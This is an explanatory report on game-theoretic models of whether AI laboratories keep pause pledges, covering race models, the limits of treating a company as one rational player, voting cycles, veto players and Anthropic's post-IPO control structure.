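# Limits of treating AI laboratories as single rational players when predicting whether they keep pause pledges

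## What do models that treat each AI lab as one player predict about pause pledges?

In AI policy, a lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are labs. A pause pledge is a lab's public commitment to stop or delay training or releasing a model under stated conditions, such as tests showing that the model is dangerous or rival labs agreeing to stop as well.

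Economists, philosophers and policy analysts have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to try to work out when labs would keep pause pledges. Most of their models treat each lab as a unitary rational actor, meaning a single decision-maker with one set of goals. This report calls them single-player models. In real labs, founders, directors, investors, cloud partners and staff all have some influence over what the lab does, and they want different things. Still, the clear predictions about pause pledges come from single-player models, and those predictions depend on the models' assumptions.

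### The race as a game with two choices

In game theory, a player's payoff is the value it puts on an outcome. A payoff can include money, safety, fame or anything else the player cares about. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Players can be in an equilibrium that all of them dislike.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of this. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces it to the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised it at the RAND research institute in 1950. In the dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium, even though it leaves both worse off than if they had kept silent.

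In a similar game, the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits gets nothing. Each hunter does best by doing what he expects the other to do, so there are two equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both chase rabbits. Neither would gain by abandoning a partner who keeps hunting the stag, so the hunters' difficulty is a lack of confidence in each other.

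People who think a pause is hopeless usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which every lab would like everyone to stop but would still rather race, whatever the others do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents this view as a payoff table, then argues against it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the kind of game depends on how likely and how bad a disaster is.

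In a simple model, two labs each choose between pausing and racing to build an AI far more capable than any person. If both race, they are equally likely to win. A lab gets W if it wins and keeps control of its system, and −L if its rival does. If either lab races, there is a probability q that the winner loses control of its system, in which case each lab gets −D. If both pause, both get 0.

A lab that races alone is sure to win the race. It gets W with probability 1 − q and suffers D with probability q, so its expected payoff is (1 − q)W − qD. The lab that paused expects −(1 − q)L − qD, because it loses the race and its pause does not protect it from the disaster. If both labs race, each has an even chance of getting W or −L when no disaster occurs, for an expected payoff of (1 − q)(W − L)/2 − qD.

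Mutual pause is an equilibrium when the expected payoff from racing alone is at most 0. This holds when (1 − q)W ≤ qD, or equivalently when q ≥ W/(W + D). If W = L = 1 and D = 12, a disaster is twelve times as bad as winning is good, and the threshold is 1/13, or about 7.7%. The table gives one lab's payoffs for a disaster probability below that threshold and for one above it.

| Outcome for the lab | Formula | q = 0.05 | q = 0.10 |
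|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival pauses | (1 − q)W − qD | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| Both race | (1 − q)(W − L)/2 − qD | −0.60 | −1.20 |
| It pauses, the rival races | −(1 − q)L − qD | −1.55 | −2.10 |

At 5%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing beats pausing by 0.35 if the rival pauses and by 0.95 if it doesn't. At 10%, a lab that knows its rival has paused would rather pause too. These numbers are illustrative, though Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have both given probabilities of 10% or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*.

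Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium at 10%, since a lab facing a racing rival gets −1.2 by racing and −2.1 by pausing. A lab's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. If it puts that probability at p, pausing gives it −2.1(1 − p) on average and racing gives it −0.3p − 1.2(1 − p). These are equal at p = 0.75, which is the required trust, the lowest probability of the rival pausing at which pausing is at least as good as racing. (When W and L are equal, the formula shortens to (1 − q)W/qD.) A lab that thinks its rival is 70% likely to pause will race, even though it puts the chance of disaster at 10% and would much prefer that both labs paused.

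The essay is right that the 7.7% threshold does not depend on L, so fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But greater fear of losing means the labs must trust each other more. Raising L from 1 to 2 increases the required trust from 75% to 82%. Extra competitors also increase it. With three labs that decide independently and have an equal chance of winning if they race, each must be about 86% sure that each of the other two will pause.

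### Does a worse disaster really hold labs back?

The threshold depends heavily on the ratio of D to W. If disaster were only as bad as winning is good, the threshold would rise to 50%, roughly where the sceptics whom the essay answers put it. A reader replied that W might well be as large as D, because the winner could direct the resources of the whole future. The same reader also made a point that is harder to dismiss, that getting advanced AI soon could save an individual decision-maker from dying of old age. That payoff belongs to a person, but in the model it counts as the lab's.

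Abraham and colleagues find the same dividing line with a different model, in which the players are two countries. Each country develops artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human mental work) at either a careful or an accelerated pace. Arriving first is worth A and arriving second is worth B. A careful country beats an accelerating one with probability x, which is less than a half, and if either country accelerates, both lose c. By accelerating against a careful rival, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting c. If c is smaller than this gain, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is an equilibrium for both countries to be careful. With A − B = 10 and x = 0.3, for example, the dividing line is c = 2.

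They also let the players choose repeatedly. Repetition is usually what might sustain a promise without enforcement, since each side can punish a breach in a later round. But AGI arrives only once, and it ends the game. In their model, the threat of punishment works if each round is unlikely to be the last and if, until AGI arrives, the players earn more when both are careful than when both rush. If the gain from cheating exceeds the shared loss, promises are therefore weakest when the players think AGI is close.

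Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches what seems to be the opposite result: a catastrophe that falls on everybody does not slow the race, however large it is. In the worked example, a lab whose rival is certain to race gets −1.2 from racing and −2.1 from pausing, so racing is better by 0.9. If the loss from disaster doubles to 24, the payoffs become −2.4 and −3.3, but the difference is still 0.9 because the disaster term is the same in both payoffs and cancels. Tan also finds that the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

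Tan attributes the conflict with the RAND model to timing. Abraham and colleagues model players who have not yet chosen, whereas Tan's model starts with a race under way and the rival already accelerating. Both results can hold, because a large shared risk sustains a mutual pause once the labs expect one but does not lead a lab to stop first while the others continue.

But the cancellation assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which is open to doubt. Suppose q is 10% when one lab races and higher when two do. If q with two racers exceeds 17.5%, the payoff from mutual racing falls below −2.1, and a lab does better to pause even if its rival races. Abraham and colleagues mention extra danger from a second accelerating player among the changes that would alter their game.

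### Where the models began

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, each team chooses how careful to be, not whether to race or stop.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's level of safety is the probability that the project succeeds. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) interpret an enmity of 0.4 to mean that a firm considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

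In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times the enmity, e. The cut also adds to the risk of disaster, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n among n teams. The gain and loss balance when safety equals μ/(en), or at full safety if that ratio is above 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and the maximum enmity of 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the enmity between the two teams is halved, both choose full safety.

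If every team knows every capability, the leader takes only as much risk as it needs to stay ahead of the runner-up, and its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. A team that is 0.3 ahead and faces an enmity of 0.6 takes half the possible precautions. A bigger lead allows more caution, but leads are often small. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster with two teams and the same settings as before is 67%, compared with 50% when no team knows any capability.

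Teams in their model cannot punish a broken promise, because every team chooses only once. A team that had pledged more safety than the equilibrium level would gain by providing slightly less than it pledged. Bova and colleagues instead study a pledge that changes the payoffs, in which firms promise to give part of an enormous future profit to good causes. If firms valued those causes as much as their own profit, promising half the prize would halve the effective enmity and reduce the 67% to about 42%.

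### Labs that can slow down and speed up again

In September 2026, after Amodei had publicly called on labs to pace frontier development, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Of the models that treat each lab as one player, theirs comes closest to a real pause pledge because firms can change their minds at any moment.

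Two firms each pick a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing at full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of the more capable firm.

The model also includes a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of society's preparations. The threshold advances on its own at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The probability of a disaster per unit of time (the hazard) stays the same or rises as the gap grows. If the frontier is already above the threshold when a pause begins, the danger continues until the threshold catches up with the existing system.

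In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh use "pacing" to mean that both firms advance with the safety threshold at speed g. Restraint in this model therefore mostly means going slower, and a firm stops completely only when it has got ahead of the safety threshold.

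The two courses can be compared using a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make endless racing from the threshold as attractive as it is under the actual hazard. The cutoffs (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α divide the possible values of the effective hazard into ranges. In one illustration, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing from an even start is not. A firm that races from a tie can guarantee itself at least the payoff from mutual racing, whatever its rival does, and at low risk that payoff is higher than the one from pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt. Above 1, constant racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows. The leader can lower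 the danger by itself because it alone sets the frontier in this model. The two-choice example has no such region, since one lab's pause there doesn't change q.

The middle region is the most relevant to pledges. Fudenberg and Koh consider an effective hazard of 0.9 and a leader exactly on the threshold with a small lead. If the leader slows until the follower catches up, and the follower then joins it in pacing, both stay safe permanently. If the follower races regardless, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once. The loss from slowing down is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to rule out a slowdown if the leader does not expect the follower to respond.

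The two firms' positions matter because only the leader's speed moves the frontier. A follower can race until it draws level without adding to the danger, and it earns more as it catches up. It also has reason to hurry because the leader is less willing to wait the longer the follower takes. The leader weighs its lead against the risk. Depending on the gap between the firms and how far behind safety is, it may pause at once, race a little longer and then pause, or never pause.

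*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the model's prediction about followers. Participants who lagged behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants were also influenced by their opponent's earlier choices. The fit is only partial, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a follower's speed is harmless until it catches up, while the participants knew they were choosing the unsafe option.

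### Hidden progress and trust

In the model so far, each firm sees exactly what the other is doing. But labs use AI models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between development and deployment, during which a rival cannot see the new capability. A firm that secretly races while its rival keeps to speed g gains a lead equal to the lag times 1 − g. If g is one half and the lag is six months, the firm that cheated is three months of full-speed work ahead by the time its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

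When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails regardless of the lag. At an intermediate hazard, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. At a high hazard, it can survive any lag, though mutual racing is still an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator with access to the lab.

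In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information helps sustain a pledge because firms can respond to a breach, but only if they can see it. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, more information instead makes a race more dangerous, because teams choose only once and news of a close race only gives them a reason to cut corners. The later model is the better guide to pledges, which need partners who observe and respond, but the earlier one is still a reason for caution about publishing who is ahead when nobody has made a pledge.

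*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. It opens with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied "I think so", and Amodei said that he would prefer that. Hassabis's reply fits a stag hunt but not a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player would carry on even if he were sure that the others would pause. Amodei's preference fits either game, and neither man risked anything by his answer.

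When danger is high in the July model, a firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop. If they find out too slowly, they can end up racing forever, which makes disaster certain eventually. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm that is unsure whether its rival is the type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With a lot of trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. At moderate trust, faster detection can make things worse before it makes them better, because each firm would rather stop second and now loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. The 75% in the worked example similarly represents trust as a single number.

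Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs during the period in which AI takes over AI research. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common rule stretches it to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1%. The comparison between policies is more useful than the figures themselves, which rest on assumptions from a published scenario and are not forecasts. When one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. Each lab bears only a share of the danger its speed creates but keeps the whole benefit of getting ahead. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

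### Six predictions

Taken together, the single-player models support the following predictions about pause pledges.

1. A lab drops an unenforced pledge once keeping it costs more than dropping it.
2. High enough shared risk makes mutual pause self-sustaining.
3. Hidden internal progress makes restraint harder.
4. Followers race and leaders may pause.
5. Labs with the same external incentives behave alike, whoever runs them.
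6. A lab keeps a pledge that its leaders mean to keep.

Prediction 1 can hold even when the likelihood and severity of the disaster stay the same. In the worked example, suppose q is 10% and a lab is 80% sure that its rival will keep its pledge. Keeping its own pledge is worth −0.42 and dropping it −0.48, so the lab keeps it. If a rumour about the rival's training plans then reduces the lab's confidence to 60%, keeping the pledge is worth −0.84 and dropping it −0.66, so the lab races.

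Predictions 5 and 6 follow from the way the models work, though no one set out to prove them. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, and Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same profit function, so if the two firms swapped names and positions, each would do what the other had been doing. Prediction 5 is that changing the people at the top changes nothing if the market, the rivals and the beliefs stay the same. The condition on beliefs matters because a stag hunt has two equilibria, and two pairs of identical labs could end up in different ones if they held different beliefs about each other. Game theory also allows a lab to care about more than profit, and Fudenberg and Koh remark that pacing would be easier to support if firms took the losses of the rest of society into account.

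Prediction 6 follows from the models' assumption that a lab does whatever it decides to do. A firm picks a speed and moves at that speed, and a team picks a level of safety and achieves it. In these models, a lab breaks its pledge only if its payoffs or beliefs have changed, or if its leaders never meant what they said. The models do not include a chief executive who wants to pause but whose board, investors or engineers will not go along.

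## When is it reasonable to treat a company as one rational player?

Most economic theory treats a firm as a single decision-maker because this simplification often predicts well, although economists know that a company is not a person. Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012), a blog post by an editor of an economics journal, quotes two economists who describe firms as "often interacting and overlapping groups". Whether the simplification also helps predict if AI labs will keep pause pledges depends on why it works elsewhere.

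### False assumptions that predict well

Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of treating a company as one rational player in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions are. For example, a theory that assumes an expert billiard player solves equations for the angles will predict his shots, even though he does no such calculation. Similarly, a firm whose decisions come from habit, argument and compromise might still behave as if one person had weighed every cost and return.

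In Friedman's view, the fact that real firms are divided is no reason to stop treating them as single players unless a theory of divided firms predicts better. He also saw little value in what businessmen say about their own decisions, and compared asking them to asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. He would presumably have given little weight to what Hassabis and Amodei said at the World Economic Forum about pausing.

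But Friedman thought an assumption could work for one question and fail for another. He used the American cigarette industry as an example. If the government raised the tax on cigarettes, he thought, an economist could predict the retail price by treating the manufacturers as identical firms with no power over prices. The same assumption would have failed in the Second World War, when the government capped prices while costs rose. Firms with no power over prices would have cut production, but the cigarette companies mostly kept to the legal prices and produced substantially more. Friedman attributed this to each firm's desire to keep its market share and the prestige of its brand.

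A single-player model is probably good enough to predict that a lab will rent more computing power when the price falls, because its founders, investors and engineers all want it to. They are much less likely to agree about whether to keep a pause pledge. Friedman's test is also hard to apply to pledges, because it relies on a long record of successful predictions and labs have made few decisions about pausing.

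### Does competition remove labs that choose badly?

Friedman expected firms to act as if they maximised profit because firms that did so would prosper and expand, while the others would lose money and could survive only with outside help. Alchian (1950) had worked out this idea of economic selection three years earlier in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, though he claimed less for it.

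Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, where only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where the traffic will be once the other cars run out of petrol, even though no traveller planned a route. The same reasoning applies to companies. If wages rise and every employer insists he won't change his workforce, the firms that happen to use less labour are still more likely to survive, so the average surviving firm uses less labour than before.

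This prediction is about the surviving firms as a group, and any particular firm may behave differently. The survivors also do not have to maximise anything. In Alchian's account, a firm survives by making a profit, which it does by being better than its actual rivals, "even if all the competitors loaf". Another economist, Sidney Winter, later objected that selection has little effect where competition is weak.

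AI labs fit the market-selection account poorly because there are only a few to select from and losses don't quickly remove them. Investors cover the losses of some labs, and Google DeepMind can draw on its parent company's profits. A lab with enough cash for thirty months could pause for six with no income and still have enough for twenty-four.

The penalty for a wrong decision can also be small. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of a leader that ought to race because its follower will not respond, slowing down reduces the leader's payoff by about 1.5%. Losses of that size would take a long time to ruin a company, and the race might end before they did.

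A more basic difficulty is that selection works only on what has already happened, and the disaster in the race models hasn't. In the worked example, if the race ends safely, a lab that raced alone gets 1, a lab that paused alone gets −1, and two labs that both raced get 0 on average. The labs that raced against a paused rival grow, whether the chance of disaster was 5% or 10%, and their choice looks wise in hindsight. Alchian observed that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky instead of the careful.

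So selection might produce labs that act as if they maximised profit, but it cannot produce labs that act as if they had correctly weighed the chance of catastrophe. Selection therefore gives some support to prediction 1, that a lab drops a pledge once keeping it costs too much, but none to prediction 2, that high enough shared risk makes a mutual pause self-sustaining. Labs can't learn the right decision by practice, either. Alchian wrote that when conditions keep changing, "Trial and error becomes survival or death." He thought a firm could find the best course by trial and error only if it could compare the results of different actions and keep improving in small steps.

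The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argue that rational-choice models, which explain behaviour by assuming that people pursue their goals consistently, are "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained" (quoted in Protevi, 2016, *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*). Under those conditions, an observer can work out people's interests from their position, and replacing one person with another would not change what happens. For example, peasants on the edge of starvation avoid risk whatever their temperaments, and a firm in a fiercely competitive market has to seek profit no matter who runs it.

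Prediction 5, that labs with the same external incentives behave alike, applies the same claim to labs. It should hold to the extent that a lab's position determines its choice. A start-up that must raise money from investors every year has less freedom than a division of a rich company. In the worked example, a lab also has little freedom when the chance of disaster is 5%, but at 10% its choice depends on what its leaders believe about their rival. A pledge could do the most good in the 10% case, where the lab's position doesn't determine what it will do.

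### Three groups and three options

Suppose a lab has some freedom to choose, and its decision depends on three internal groups, each with shared interests and some influence over what the lab does. A new model has produced alarming test results. The lab can pause work on the model, use it only internally, or release it to the public.

| Internal group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
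|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Internal use | Pause | Release |
| Investors | Release | Internal use | Pause |
| Safety staff | Pause | Release | Internal use |

The executives like internal use because the model would speed up their research without exposing the company to lawsuits. The investors want revenue. The safety staff want a pause, but they would choose release over internal use because outsiders can at least examine a released model.

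If each group has one vote, internal use beats a pause by two votes to one, because the executives and investors prefer it. The investors and safety staff prefer release to internal use, but the executives and safety staff prefer a pause to release. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, a possibility that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't produce a winner either, because each option gets three points.

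The lab has no consistent ranking of the three options, even though each group within it does. A single-player model assigns a payoff to every outcome, and no three payoffs can rank internal use above a pause, release above internal use, and a pause above release. This lab could choose a pause over release in one vote and then abandon the pause for internal use in a later vote, even if the danger, the rival and everyone's beliefs stayed the same. In a single-player model, a lab has no reason to break its pledge in those circumstances.

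Cycles need not be common. Three groups can rank three options in 216 combinations, of which only 12, or about 5.6%, produce a cycle. If every group placed the options on the same scale from cautious to bold and preferred those closest to its own favourite, there would be no cycle. The cycle here arises because the safety staff object to secrecy as well as to speed. If they ranked internal use second, internal use would beat both alternatives, and the majority's ranking would match the executives'.

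Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule solves the problem in general. His theorem covers rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Such a rule must make one individual a dictator, whose preferences always prevail, if it meets three conditions. It gives a consistent ranking whatever the individuals prefer, respects any preference they all share, and ranks any two options only by how individuals rank those two. However a lab designs its committee, it therefore has to tolerate some inconsistency, let irrelevant options affect its choice, limit the disagreements that can arise, or let one person decide.

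Someone usually decides what a committee votes on and in what order. Suppose the executives want internal use and first call a vote between a pause and release. The pause wins, then loses to internal use. As long as each group votes for the option it prefers in each round, the option held back until last always wins.

Groups that look ahead are harder for the executives to steer. If they know that internal use will be voted on last, they can see that choosing the pause first would lead to internal use, while release would survive the final vote. Investors and safety staff both prefer release to internal use, so release wins. The executives would do better to save the pause for the last vote. The first vote would then be between internal use, which would go on to beat the pause, and release, which would lose to it. Executives and investors prefer internal use to the pause, so they would choose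 internal use. Whether or not the groups look ahead, an agenda-setter who understands how the others vote can make a divided lab look as if it had settled preferences.

If a founder has the last word, the lab's ranking is the founder's own and there is no cycle. Whether a lab has such a person depends on who holds the control rights. A lab like this fits a single-player model, but prediction 5 no longer holds. Suppose that its founder considers disaster twelve times as bad as winning is good, and her successor considers it only six times as bad. The founder will keep a mutual pause if the chance of disaster is above about 7.7%, and the successor will keep one if it is above about 14.3%. At 10%, the founder would pause if she were sure that the rival would too, but her successor would race, even though the market, the rival and the danger were the same.

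### Directors who all mean to keep the pledge

Arrow's theorem concerns preferences. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed that groups have a similar problem with judgements about facts, and pause pledges usually depend on facts. Suppose a lab has promised to pause if its new model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate. Its three directors all intend to honour the promise, but they read the evidence differently.

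| Director | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Must the lab pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The lab carries on if the board votes directly on whether to pause, but it pauses if the board votes on the two conditions separately and then applies the pledge's wording to the results. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike can guarantee consistent judgements in cases like this.

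List and Pettit still argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent, with its own beliefs and goals that last over time, if it organises its decisions to keep them consistent. It must then sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject, as this board does if it pauses.

The example counts against prediction 6, that a lab keeps a pledge its leaders mean to keep. Every director in the example means to keep the pledge, but whether the lab keeps it depends on which question the chair puts to a vote.

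### How groups play in experiments

None of this shows that groups usually decide worse than individuals. In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, Charness and Sutter (2012) reviewed economics research, most of it experimental, and concluded that groups are more likely than individuals to make the choices that standard game theory predicts.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer very little. Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv (1998), whose experiment Charness and Sutter describe in *Suggested further reading*, compared individuals with groups in a single round of the game. The groups offered less than the individuals did and were willing to accept less.

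Social psychologists have compared how pairs of individuals and pairs of groups play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, which give players reasons both to cooperate and to compete. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues combined 130 comparisons and found that groups are generally more competitive with each other than individuals are. They attribute the difference to greater fear and greed between groups.

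In the worked example, either fear or greed is reason enough to race at a 5% chance of disaster. At 10%, a greedy lab has nothing to gain by racing against a rival that pauses, but a fearful lab will still race if it expects its rival to. If groups are quicker than individuals to suspect each other, they may not reach the 75% trust required for a pause, and may race even when both could have paused. The experiments therefore support modelling labs as self-interested players, but also suggest that those players will find it hard to trust each other.

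How a group decides may matter too. Insko, Hoyle and colleagues (1988), in *Individual-group discontinuity*, studied what would make three separate people dealing with another three as competitive as a real group, including the role of a consensus rule, which requires the members of each side to agree on a choice. If having to agree makes people more competitive, a board that decides by consensus could be more inclined to race than its members would be separately.

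But members of an experimental group typically share its winnings, so they want the same thing and only have to work out how to get it. A company's executives, investors and safety staff may want different things. The experiments are good evidence that groups can pursue a common goal effectively, but much weaker evidence that people with conflicting goals will act as if they shared one.

### What race modellers concede

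*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to build superintelligence or pause. The paper lists a simplification among its limitations: "We treat nations themselves as rational actors." It notes that policy really comes from many people within each nation who are playing games of their own. A governing party, for example, wants to stay in power, which may lead it to make short-term decisions against the nation's long-term interest.

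The difference could be enough to reverse their result. For two equally advanced states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formula makes a mutual pause stable if losing control of the AI is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Suppose losing control is three times as bad for the country, but the governing party expects to be out of office before most of the harm occurs and counts only 40% of it. For the party, losing control is then only 1.2 times as bad as winning is good, which is below the threshold, so the party races.

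Tan calls the players "two risk-neutral sovereign agents" and lists three limitations of the model: it has only two players, they learn about safety at the same rate, and a disaster would harm them equally. A model without these limitations could still give each player a single set of goals. Roussel and colleagues warn that extra complications can make a model harder to understand and less widely applicable. They have a point, since a modeller who adds enough internal groups can explain almost any behaviour.

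Political scientists have long had the same difficulty with governments. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with three models. His rational-actor model treats each government as one player choosing the best means to its ends. His organisational-process model treats a government's behaviour as the output of departments that follow established routines. This model helps explain why Soviet crews laid out their missile sites in Cuba much as they did at home, which made the sites easier for American analysts to recognise. In his governmental-politics model, officials with different interests and amounts of power bargain with each other, and the result may be something none of them would have chosen. The lab with the voting cycle is a simple case of governmental politics.

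### When the simplification is safe

Forecasters can safely treat a lab as one player if a single person or body makes the final decision and everyone else carries it out. The payoffs in the model are then the decision-maker's, so forecasters need to know who decides and what that person or body wants. Prediction 5 no longer holds if a successor would want something else.

A lab with several decision-makers can also act as one player if they share goals. When founders, investors and staff rank the outcomes alike, they will make the same choice whether they decide by majority vote, by consensus or by leaving it to one of them. Prediction 6 also becomes more plausible, because nobody inside the lab wants to obstruct its leaders. But people who share goals can still disagree about the facts, as the three directors did. And if every group would drop the pledge once a rival released a stronger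 model, treating the lab as one player will predict that decision correctly, even if the groups disagree about everything else.

Treating a deeply divided lab as one rational player is safe only if competition leaves it no choice. This would be the case if any lab that paused soon ran out of money or customers. Prediction 5 would then hold whoever was in charge, but no lab would keep a costly pledge for long.

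## Who inside a lab can order, block or end a pause?

At Meta and xAI, one man at each company can order a pause, and nobody else inside has the votes to overrule him. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the decision may involve a chief executive, a board, a safety committee or a parent company. Their legal powers matter, but so does what happens when they disagree, because a lab that can't reach a decision continues what it was already doing.

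### Why the default matters

The political scientist George Tsebelis studied the same problem in governments. In *Veto Players* (2002), he defined a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the current course can change. If both chambers of a parliament must pass a law, for example, each is a veto player. Tsebelis argued that policy generally becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart.

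If three bodies in a lab must all agree before it changes course, and each independently agrees 80% of the time, the lab changes course only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Giving several bodies inside a lab a veto can make a pause more or less likely, depending on whether work stops or continues when they disagree. Suppose a model produces alarming test results, and three bodies each independently have an 80% chance of wanting to pause. If work continues unless all three agree to stop, the lab pauses 51% of the time. If work stops unless all three agree to continue, the lab pauses 99% of the time.

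In the worked example with a 10% chance of disaster, the required trust is 75%, so a rival would race against the first lab and pause alongside the second, even though the people in both labs hold the same views. It would also pause alongside a lab with a single decision-maker who had an 80% chance of pausing. Bodies in the same lab see the same test results and talk to each other, so their opinions are unlikely to be independent. If all three bodies always agreed, the chance of a pause would be 80% whatever the default.

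Counting vetoes can also be misleading if some bodies want nearly the same thing. Suppose a chief executive wants to delay a model by two months, the board by six and a safety committee by nine, and each prefers whichever delay is closer to the length it wants. If the default is no delay, the chief executive will accept only delays shorter than four months, so the other two can't get a longer one. If a six-month pause is already in force, it stays in force, because the board rejects any change. A fourth body that wanted a five-month delay would make no difference in either case. Tsebelis called this absorption, meaning that a new veto player has no effect if its preferences lie between those of the existing ones.

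### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. The seven co-founders jointly hold a Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, holds a Class T share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

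Dario Amodei, the chief executive, shares control of the 50.1% with the other founders. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides, so four founders who agree can win most shareholder votes. If there is no majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders, which leaves the result to the other shareholders. Issuing more Class A shares doesn't dilute the founders' power, because the weight of the Class F share adjusts.

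The founders lose this power some time after fewer than three of them remain. Libnanews, using the final prospectus, describes a wait of 90 days and then another 450, about a year and a half in total. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, a column about the preliminary prospectus, puts the wait at about three years. After that, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Staggered terms slow changes to a board, so they would tend to preserve whatever pause policy it had at the time.

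Neither special share gives its holders a vote on whether to train or release a model. Executives make those decisions under the board's supervision, and the shares matter because they determine who sits on the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the prospectus, the trust explicitly has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust can't dismiss Amodei either, and can only elect directors who might do so (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*).

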